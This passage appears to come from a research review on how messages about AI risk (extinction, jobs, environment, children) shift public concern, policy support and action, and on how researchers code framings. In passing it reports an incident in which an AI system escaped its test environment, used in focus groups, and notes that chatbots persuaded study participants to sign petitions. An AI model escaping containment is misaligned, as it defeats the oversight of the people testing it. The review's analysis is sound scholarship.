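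People may also be poor judges of what would move them. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. This casts doubt on the claim that messages about jobs have the highest potential to mobilise the public, since a person could find the jobs message the most compelling of the four and respond by signing up for a course rather than taking political action.

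Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge having no direct evidence that these reasons apply to AI. As a counterexample to the first reason, they cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that engaged the public with a threat of mass death. They respond that many viewers then had lived through the Second World War and could imagine ruined cities, which suggests that unfamiliarity may be a bigger obstacle than fear of death.

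Three of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation or the Centre for Future Generations, and the paper openly aims to mobilise the public. It does not dismiss the risk of extinction, but argues that anger about everyday harms could produce testing, audits and liability rules that would later help against catastrophes too. Its authors therefore have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, although they do have a strategy to recommend. They concede that a campaign about everyday harms might win only age limits for chatbots. That concern is reasonable, because a test of how a chatbot talks to teenagers would not show whether an AI agent can escape from a data centre.

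Environmental harms motivated people most in a preregistered trial that Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran in March 2026. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by an AI safety advocate, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

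Extinction came last in both studies, but jobs did not come first in both. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental theme, which might have ranked first. A score of 14 on the British index does not mean that 14 percent of people would act, and the post omits how many people signed the petition after reading about each harm. If the extinction group signed nearly as often as the others, the gap between 14 and 100 would exaggerate the practical difference.

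Beyond the survey, the post supports its case by noting that about 300 people attended the largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against a single data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through London. Citing a Seismic Foundation survey, the post also says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's research as evidence that such concern has held steady at around 60 percent. The two figures presumably come from different questions, and neither is good evidence that warnings about extinction have backfired.

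### Comparing a message with no message

Experiments with a control group can show whether a message changes people's views at all. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports the earliest example for AI, the "Pandora's box" experiment of March 2020, which had a sample of 1,936 American adults. Some read one sentence saying that AI could "spell the end of humanity", among other dangers, and others read one sentence about AI making people safer and solving the world's problems. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 after the first sentence, 2.59 after the second and 2.50 among people who read neither.

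Neither sentence had an effect that the researchers could distinguish from chance when compared with no sentence. Support was 0.17 standard deviations higher among people who read the hopeful sentence than among those who read the gloomy one. At that difference, a randomly chosen reader of the hopeful sentence would be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader of the gloomy one about 55 percent of the time. Pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but support was lowest, at 2.22, when the gloomy sentence appeared with images of murderous film robots. The study took place more than two years before ChatGPT, and a single sentence is a weak treatment, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a longer warning would do today.

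Longer texts have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave some Americans a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Others read a similar article about its risks in the same areas, such as students no longer learning to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI. The final groups had 829, 877 and 1,330 people. On seven-point scales, the article about risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the one about benefits raised it by 0.24. That drop is about 11 percent of the scale's length, compared with about 2 percent for the "Pandora's box" sentence.

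Support for federal regulation moved less. The article about risks raised it by 0.21 points, and the article about benefits did not lower it. People who read about the risks also agreed more strongly, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI. This is close to the precautionary principle, so the article may have changed who people thought should bear the burden of proof.

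The experiment cannot show which harm caused the effect, because each article covered several. It also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not exclude anyone in the control group. The people who remained in the article groups may therefore have been more attentive or interested than the control group, which could account for part of the difference.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment that varied the tone of messages about catastrophic AI risk. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, with funding from Lightspeed Grants, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful version emphasized the dangers, the hopeful version described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed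 version moved from fear to hope. The control group read no article.

The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave the risk the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were too small to say that one was better.

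Existential risk came last among the six themes in the best-worst ranking, yet articles about catastrophic AI increased support for regulation compared with reading nothing. These findings are compatible because the ranking only compares themes with each other. A theme can come last and still increase support, and an article about jobs might have increased it even more. Articles also have room for explanation that short messages lack.

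Johanna thinks the hopeful article did well partly because it made regulation seem more likely to work. In the earlier model of attitudes, it may have changed people's beliefs about a remedy as well as how much weight they gave the danger. But the experiment randomly assigned articles, not emotions or beliefs. The hopeful article contained different facts from the fearful one, and each tone had only one article, so something other than tone could explain the different results. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The comparison with the control group is the most reliable part.

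### Making a distant danger believable

A message can fail because people do not believe it. In July 2026, the polling firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants supported six specific safety measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. But the script's case for worrying relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

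For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, stressing that the AI had escaped its test environment. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of future dangers no longer looked like fearmongering.

This result is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effect. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear about the incident or the warnings, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds. For the August version, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped, or the August groups could have been easier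 to persuade. Engagious was also looking for a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so it had a reason to revise the script until it worked.

The focus groups suggest another explanation for the low rank of existential risk. Messages about jobs and children usually concern things people have seen or can easily picture, while messages about extinction are usually forecasts. The best-worst test may therefore have measured a preference for concrete messages as much as a preference between harms. A randomised experiment could separate the two by presenting each harm through either a real case or a forecast. One group would read about a person who lost a job to AI, another about a forecast of mass unemployment, a third about an AI system that escaped a test, and a fourth about a forecast of extinction. If the escape did as well as the lost job, campaigners could keep raising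 the risk of losing control.

Giving a forecast a nearer date seems to be a poor substitute for a real case. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by a different year: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

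According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the forecasts together slightly increased worry about unemployment but did not meaningfully change support for any policy. The university's summary says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the only forecast that raised worry by a statistically significant amount on its own was the one for 2060. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible. The 2060 result does not show that this forecast worried people more than the one for 2026, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance.

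The result is a reason for caution about building a campaign on jobs just because they rank first. People can already care so much about a harm that another message about it changes little. They may also accept the forecast but dislike the remedy. However, Menon and Zhang asked mostly about help for workers, and someone who opposes a universal basic income might still support safety tests.

Live argument may be able to change people's views where a date cannot. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. The survey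 asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded.

The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, which overstates the change. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two moved down and none moved up. Newcomers may have learned more or been less able to spot weak arguments, but ten experts are too few to tell which.

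The survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from everything else about the evening. Little else could have changed people's minds in an hour, but some may have given higher answers because the speaker plainly wanted them to. About 180 people attended, and those who left early or skipped the second survey may have been less impressed. The audience was also unusual, since 93 percent already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of voters in a 2023 national poll. Soares also helped write the study of his own event. Researchers could have seen how much of the shift came from his arguments if another speaker had argued the opposite case to a similar audience.

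### Concern, policy support and action

The table shows what each study found about the three kinds of outcome. A dash means the study's main findings include no result for that outcome.

| Study and message | Concern | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi: extinction headlines | Perceived capability for catastrophe up 0.25–0.28 on a 5-point scale | – | – |
| Johanna: fearful article on catastrophe | Highest risk rating 9%, against 2% in the control group | Up for a federal agency and for a pause | Small rise in plans to read or talk about the risk |
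| Article on everyday risks, May 2024 | Expected effects of AI worse by 0.80 on a 7-point scale | Federal regulation up 0.21 on a 7-point scale | – |
| UC Merced: dated forecasts of job automation | Slight rise | No meaningful change | – |
| Kestin and Soares: talk on extinction | Mean probability up 6 points | – | – |
| Trippenbach and colleagues: 18 short messages | – | – | Jobs first, existential risk last |
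| British trial: several harms | – | – | Environment 100, extinction 14 |

Concern rose in every study that measured it, and it was generally easier to change than support for a policy. The May 2024 article worsened people's view of AI's effects by 0.80 points but raised support for regulation by only about a quarter as much. The job forecasts made people slightly more worried without changing which policies they wanted. These results fit Sahn and colleagues' earlier finding that a frightening description of a problem does not by itself increase support for a solution. Support for regulation may also have had less room to grow because it was already high.

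Neither of the other outcomes is a safe basis for predicting action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI chatbots tried to change participants' attitudes or get them to do something, such as sign a real petition or give money to charity. The chatbots succeeded at both, but there was no evidence that their effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. The finding may not carry over exactly to headlines or campaign slogans, which differ from a conversation with a chatbot, but it is a good reason not to assume that a message that changes people's concern will also change how many sign a petition.

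Extinction messages appear weak mostly in studies of willingness to act, and effective mostly in studies of concern and policy support. Much of the apparent conflict would disappear if researchers measured all three outcomes in the same people. They could randomly assign people to see a message about extinction, jobs or children, or no message at all, ask how worried they were and whether they supported the same testing law, and then offer everyone a real petition for that law to sign.

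The right message also depends on who the campaigner needs to persuade. The post on the British trial advises against leading with extinction with the public, but it also reports that ControlAI, a campaign group, used warnings about catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures. A legislator can act on a danger that few voters think about, and a private meeting leaves time to explain it. A campaigner who needs thousands of signatures quickly would probably do better with a harm that people can already see.

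## How opposing framings, speakers and parties change the effect

A campaigner can choose which harm to talk about, but her opponents can talk about something else. In most experiments so far, people read one message, heard no reply and answered questions within minutes. In a public debate, voters also hear the other side, often repeatedly over months, and from speakers they may not trust.

Suppose a supporters' message about catastrophe raises support for the testing law by 10 points among people who hear nothing else, and an opponents' message about government control lowers it by 8. Suppose also that the two cancel out for anyone who hears both. If 30 percent of voters hear only the supporters' message, 20 percent hear only the opponents' message and the rest hear both or neither, overall support rises by 1.4 points (3 − 1.6). An experiment that compared readers of the catastrophe message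 with people who read nothing would show a 10-point increase.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined the results of 138 experiments and found that framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Framing effects were small when people saw competing framings.

Experiments can also understate a message's effect. If people have already heard a warning many times, reading it again may change little, even if it changed their minds the first time. An experiment on extinction warnings today would probably have this problem, because Jacob Coxon's post spread so widely.

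### When both sides speak

Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported the best-known experiments on competing framings in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). One concerned a proposal to limit urban growth, and the other an extremist group's right to hold a rally. For the growth proposal, a separate group of people first rated how persuasive various arguments were. Preserving open space was a strong argument in favour, and economic cost was a strong one against. The weak arguments were that the limits would build stronger communities and that voters did not know enough to decide such a complicated matter. Participants then read different combinations of these arguments, with some arguments repeated.

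A strong argument changed opinions when it appeared alone, but a weak one mostly did not. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. When people heard a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other, they moved towards the strong one, and the weak one could even push them further that way. An argument's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. An opponent of AI testing might therefore do better to make one strong argument about official power than to add three weak ones.

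In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault studied whose opinions change when people hear competing arguments. They, too, asked people about an extremist rally. People who heard only about free speech or only about public safety tended to move towards the side they had heard, even if it clashed with their own values. People who heard both arguments were more likely to choose the side that fitted their values. In the earlier model of attitudes, each argument shifts people's weights towards its own side, and hearing both lets people return to the weights they started with.

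If this holds for AI, most people who hear a debate between survival and freedom would side with the values they already hold, and few would change their minds. But people can follow their values only if they know which policy serves those values. Someone who cares about both safety and liberty also needs to know whether officials or independent laboratories would run the tests, and she couldn't learn that from either slogan.

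Timing also matters. In a later study, *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated opposing messages by days or weeks. The most recent message usually had the most influence because the earlier one's effect had faded, although people who had formed a firm opinion after the first message tended to resist the second. A group that saves its advertising for the last week before a vote may therefore gain an advantage unrelated to the quality of its argument.

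### Three speeches about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested rival accounts of what AI will do to the economy. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Three groups each read a short speech by an invented politician, and a control group read none:

- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
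- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the effects uncertain and promised to do both.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The petitions made much the same arguments as the speeches. The table gives the control group's answers and the change in percentage points after each speech.

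| | Wants politicians to intervene | Would sign any petition | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speech | 64% | 45% | 12% | 16% | 17% |
| Optimistic speech | −2.6 | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Balanced speech | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic speech | +6.7 | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

Changes of 2.3 points or more meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance, and the smaller ones do not. (The optimistic speech's effect on intervention misses that standard in a simpler test that ignores differences in age, education and so on.)

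Each speech moved people's views on intervention toward its own position. The pessimistic speech also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when explaining their answer. Support for specific policies matched the speeches less closely, since all three, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution.

Surprisingly, no speech clearly increased support for the petition that matched it. The optimistic speech reduced support for the pessimistic petition, the balanced speech reduced support for the optimistic one, and both left fewer people willing to sign any petition. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces both engagement and polarisation. They think this helps to explain why party leaders had said so little about AI. Populist parties look for issues that divide people, but the public was fairly moderate on AI. Mainstream parties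 could not count on their usual promises of redistribution or regulation to win votes, and nobody yet knew which voters AI would help or hurt.

Polarisation fell, but the table shows that the balanced petition gained few supporters, if any. Its share among people willing to sign a petition rose by 3.9 points after the optimistic speech and 6.1 points after the balanced speech, mostly because fewer people were willing to sign the other petitions.

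There are other possible reasons for the drop in engagement:

- **Reassurance.** Most of the optimistic speech's effect came from people who no longer wanted to sign the pessimistic petition. They may have become less worried about AI without losing interest in politics.
- **Doubt.** The drop was concentrated among people who had given no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. A speech that calls the future uncertain gives them little reason to pick a side.
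- **Expected failure.** In a follow-up survey, even people who had chosen the optimistic petition expected the others to collect more signatures, so signing it may have seemed pointless.
- **Tiredness.** People who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. But readers of the pessimistic speech did this too, and their willingness to sign did not fall, so tiredness can be the cause only if alarm made up for it.

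The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is too general. The pessimistic speech did not reduce mobilization potential, and it is the speech that most resembles what a campaigner for AI rules would say. The politician also had no party. Nobody heard two politicians disagree, so the experiment compares rival speeches but does not show how people respond when they hear both.

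The drop was clear only in the United States, where it was about 5 points for both speeches. In Germany and Italy it was between 1 and 3 points and could have been due to chance, though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the countries differ. All these figures are for what people said they would do. Only about 3 percent later signed a petition on the website, and Battiston and colleagues could not link those signatures to the speeches.

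About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy views. The effect of a single speech faded quickly, as Chong and Druckman's work on timing would suggest, so a party that wanted a lasting effect would have to repeat its message.

### Who is speaking

A framing's effect also depends on who presents it. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), Druckman gave students arguments about government help for the poor and attributed them either to Colin Powell, a widely respected former general, or to Jerry Springer, a talk-show host. The framing changed opinions only when it came from Powell. Distrust may also explain why warnings from AI executives left conservative focus groups unconvinced.

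Unions usually warn about jobs and civil rights groups about discrimination, so in ordinary news it is hard to tell whether readers are reacting to the message or its source. To separate the two, Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, randomly varied both what a media message said and who delivered it in a representative US survey. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation at work and the social effects of large language models. The researchers measured support for policies to regulate AI.

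*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) used a similar design with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Each text cited either a scientific study or a news article, and a control group read nothing.

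On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, and the positive one raised it by 21. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies changed much less, rising by 5 points after the negative text and falling by 4 after the positive one, though the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The positive text had a larger effect, 15 points, on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling, a policy close to its subject. A message seems to have the most effect on support for the policy it describes, so a story about AI's electricity use may do little to change support for a law on safety tests.

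Whether the good news came from scientists or journalists affected only one outcome, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. This is limited evidence against source effects, because the two versions were nearly identical apart from a few words naming the source, and the news articles also reported research. Neither source belonged to a party or had an obvious stake in the answer. A reader who would believe both a scientist and a reporter might still reject the same figures from an AI company or an opposing politician.

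Every version of the text also made people feel less informed about AI and the environment, by roughly 4 to 5 points, perhaps because they had not realised how much there was to know. If a speech about jobs has the same effect, that could be one reason some of Battiston and colleagues' participants decided not to sign anything.

### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

Once parties take sides, voters can use their party's position as a shortcut. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave Americans strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and immigration, together with the parties' positions. People tended to follow the stronger argument when the parties seemed moderate. When the parties seemed polarised, they followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and felt more confident in the opinion they reached.

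In *Reality Bites*, Bechtel and colleagues (2015) found something similar in an experiment during a heated Swiss referendum campaign on immigration policy. Framings and party cues strengthened voters' existing party attachments, whichever side the message supported. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the speeches mostly moved people who initially disagreed with them. The pessimistic speech, for instance, raised concern about job losses mainly among optimists. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the contrast is that voters in 2024 did not yet have a party line on AI to defend.

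In early 2026, opinion on AI regulation still did not divide firmly along party lines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. It also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better or worse than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent said "about the same", a larger share than gave that answer on any other issue.

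AI was still a partisan issue, though less so than others. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans thought Harris would have handled it better, a gap of 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Democrats and Republicans differed by only 24 points when asked whether government had done too little, so much of the 65-point gap probably reflects opinions of Trump and Harris rather than of AI. The larger gap also suggests that opinion could divide quickly if voters came to see a testing law as one party's project.

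The groups that spent on the 2026 midterm elections had reason to avoid that. Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped fund, backed candidates who favoured light regulation. Its main rival, Public First, was founded by two former members of Congress, one from each party, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its political arm. Both networks had separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates, so voters could hear from a group that seemed to be on their side.

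Some of the advertising barely concerned AI. When Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, ran for Congress, Leading the Future's Democratic arm attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, whose software immigration officers use. The tactic makes sense if most voters in the district like AI rules and dislike immigration raids. Because of such ads, a candidate's victory or defeat is weak evidence of which framing of AI persuaded people.

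Political advertising often has less effect than people might expect from its cost. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Voters might also be easier to persuade on an issue without clear party lines, such as AI in early 2026.

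Alliances across party lines could keep concern about AI from becoming partisan. James Czerniawski's column in Blaze Media mentions a "pro-human" event with Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Because the two agree on so little else, a voter who sees them agree about AI might reasonably infer that the concern is not a partisan tactic. But the alliance also gives almost everyone a speaker to distrust. Czerniawski says that political connections cannot settle the policy question, but he uses this distrust when he reminds conservative readers that Sanders has spent his career denouncing capitalism.

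Such an alliance can also agree more easily on a warning than on a law. A populist who distrusts both Washington and Silicon Valley may cheer a speech against AI companies but oppose the federal agency that would license them. Voters could split in the same way, since the 53 percent of Republicans who want more regulation may not want the regulation that Democrats would write.

### Whether opinion still guides policy

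If changing the wording of a question can change the majority, a politician who claims to follow public opinion may be following whoever wrote the question. The political scientist Larry Bartels made this argument in *Democracy with Attitudes* (2003). He thinks people have attitudes but often lack the definite preferences that democratic theory requires. When two descriptions of the same choice produce opposite majorities, as in the disease problem, the public's wishes don't make either one the true majority.

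In *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that American leaders used polls less to choose policies than to find appealing words for policies they had already chosen. Both sides of the AI debate also look for appealing words for positions they already hold. Engagious, for example, tested its script to build support for safety guardrails, but did not ask its focus groups to design them.

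Defenders of democracy answer that manipulation is hard when opponents can reply. Chong and Druckman's strong arguments cancelled each other out, and Sniderman and Theriault's participants went back to their values. Conversation can help too. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read one of two articles about campaign finance, and some then discussed it in small groups. The framing effect disappeared in groups whose members had read different articles, but persisted in groups where everyone had read the same one.

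Discussion may also leave people better informed. Amsalem and Nir (2019) combined 134 studies of 412,933 people and found that people who talk about politics more tend to know more about it. They read this as support for deliberative democracy, though knowing more about politics probably also leads people to talk about it more.

In Chong and Druckman's experiments, a "strong" argument was one that people found persuasive, whether or not it was true. A vivid but baseless claim about AI could therefore count as strong and beat a careful reply. Competition between framings protects only the people who hear both sides, and someone whose friends and news sources all agree is in the same position as Druckman and Nelson's one-sided groups.

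Competition between framings can also leave out options. If one side calls for a ban and the other for no rules, voters may hear both cases in full and never learn that they could have mandatory standards, which most of them prefer to either. More debate between the same two sides would not fix this unless someone presented the third option.

The sceptical argument is strong for a ban on more powerful AI, because support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative offered. It is much weaker for mandatory safety tests, which large majorities supported even after reading the case against them. The surveys on safety tests didn't include a comparison group that read no arguments, so they can't show how many people changed their minds because of the objections. Unstable public opinion is a poor explanation for why Congress has still not passed a testing law.

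## How researchers trace framings through texts and into policy

Another possible explanation is that legislators describe AI differently from the people they represent. To check this, researchers have to identify framings in speeches, news stories and policy documents, which they can now do fairly well. They find it much harder to show that a framing changed a law rather than merely justified a decision somebody had already made.

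### Four parts of a framing

Much of this research uses a list from Entman's *Framing* (1993) of four things a text can do: define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. In Entman's example, American news during the Cold War treated foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

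The table applies the list to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement about AI and extinction, and to Senator Ted Cruz's remark that the way to beat China is to innovate faster, not to "saddle" AI developers with European-style rules.

| Part | Extinction statement | Cruz's remark |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI could wipe out humanity | China could win the AI race |
| Cause | AI itself, with no company or practice named | Rules that slow American developers |
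| Moral judgement | The danger deserves the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Only a hint, in the word "saddle" |
| Remedy | None | Faster innovation without European-style rules |

A text does not need all four parts, and a gap such as the extinction statement's missing remedy can be revealing.

Entman thinks omissions can matter as much as what a text includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American news coverage was mostly about whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first, and gave little attention to negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A researcher who records only what a text contains will miss such omissions. It helps to start with a list of possible remedies, such as those from a ban to self-regulation, and note which ones never appear. Cruz's remark mentions no option between European-style rules and leaving developers alone.

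### Getting two readers to agree

Readers might disagree about whether "saddle" expresses a moral judgement, so researchers write a codebook that defines each category, with examples and rules for borderline cases. Two people then use it to code the same texts independently and compare their answers.

The percentage of matching answers can be misleading, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

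$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how often the coders disagree, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if someone paired all their answers at random. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders check 20 statements for a moral judgement. Both answer "yes" for 2 statements and "no" for 16, and they disagree about the other 2. They agree 90 percent of the time, but only 6 of their 40 answers are "yes", so randomly paired answers would disagree just 26 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.26, or about 0.62. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions, so these coders should improve their codebook. If half of their answers had been "yes", the same 90 percent agreement would have given an alpha just above 0.8.

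Discussion can improve agreement between coders considerably. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined American news about the 2022 mpox outbreak. Two of the researchers described seven frames using Entman's four parts and looked for them in 100 articles. They agreed 86 percent of the time at first and 95 percent after discussing their differences, which raised Cohen's kappa, a score similar to alpha, from 0.57 to 0.84. The second score probably overstates the codebook's reliability, because the coders had already discussed their disagreements. A stricter test would have someone who missed those discussions code the articles using the codebook.

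Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. If a codebook counted every mention of China as race framing, two careful coders would both mislabel an article on Chinese hospitals.

### What language models add

A language model can read a million speeches in dozens of languages, far more than two people could. In Kunjar and colleagues' test, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached an average kappa of 0.63, slightly above the human coders' score before they discussed their coding. It scored a nearly perfect 0.95 on articles about racial disparities and the disease's name, but only 0.42 on debates about how strongly to respond to the outbreak. Two freely available models did worse overall and too often found frames that were not there. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

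False positives can make a rare framing look much more common than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles use survival framing. A model correctly flags 45 of them, but also flags a tenth of the other 950. It would report 140 articles, or 14 percent, when the true figure is 5 percent. Adding more articles would not help, because the model would keep wrongly flagging them at the same rate.

Researchers can estimate the error by having people code a random sample. But one overall correction is not enough if the model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. If it wrongly flagged left-wing speeches more often than right-wing ones, it could create a false difference between parties.

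The question researchers ask the model also matters. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) includes a prompt for judging whether a sentence from a parliamentary speech on AI contains a frame, using Entman's definition. Nearly every political sentence stresses one thing over another, so a model could reasonably answer "yes" almost every time. Asking whether the speaker presents AI as a threat or an opportunity gives a more useful answer that people can check more easily.

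### Nuclear power, modified food and nanotubes

Researchers were tracing framings of new technologies long before they had language models. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, quoted by Druckman, define a frame as "a central organizing idea or story line". Their *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989) follows American coverage in television news, news magazines, cartoons and opinion columns from 1945 until after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

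"Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power" (Gamson and Modigliani, 1989) sorts media coverage into "packages", each with its own central idea, images and catchphrases. The "progress" package presented nuclear power as a source of economic growth and had almost no competition through the 1950s and most of the 1960s. Later packages included "runaway", in which people had unleashed a power they could not control, and "public accountability", in which companies put profit before safety. Both resemble current complaints about AI. However, the "progress" package went almost unchallenged for about twenty years, whereas the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI came only six months after the release of ChatGPT.

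The news media paid little attention when a reactor near Detroit partly melted down in 1966, but the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 became a national drama. Gamson and Modigliani argue that journalists in 1966 had no familiar story about nuclear danger to fit the accident into, and that by 1979 they had several. Their explanation is plausible, but the accidents also differed. Three Mile Island remained a crisis for days, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave.

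Public support for building more reactors also fell over the period. Gamson and Modigliani treated news and public opinion as two systems that develop side by side and influence each other, since journalists also respond to what the public already thinks. They therefore did not conclude that the coverage had simply caused the fall in support.

Experiments can isolate one direction of influence. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions About Emergent Technologies* (2011), James Druckman and Toby Bolsen report giving people arguments for or against genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon used in energy and electronics. The arguments raised points such as cheaper energy or risks to health, and some of them cited a scientific finding.

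Arguments that cited a finding were little more persuasive than those that didn't. Once people had formed an opinion, they judged new facts by it, so supporters of a technology found favourable evidence more convincing than opponents did. If the same happens with AI, people who first heard about it as a threat may draw different conclusions from the same safety test than people who first heard about it as progress. The effect could be weaker for AI, though, because many people use it every day and can compare what they hear with their own experience.

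### How politicians and journalists describe AI

The largest recent study of politicians' language is about AI and jobs. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search found 19,411 that might concern AI, and a Gemini model identified 5,317 that connected it with work. The model then recorded whether each speaker saw a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done:

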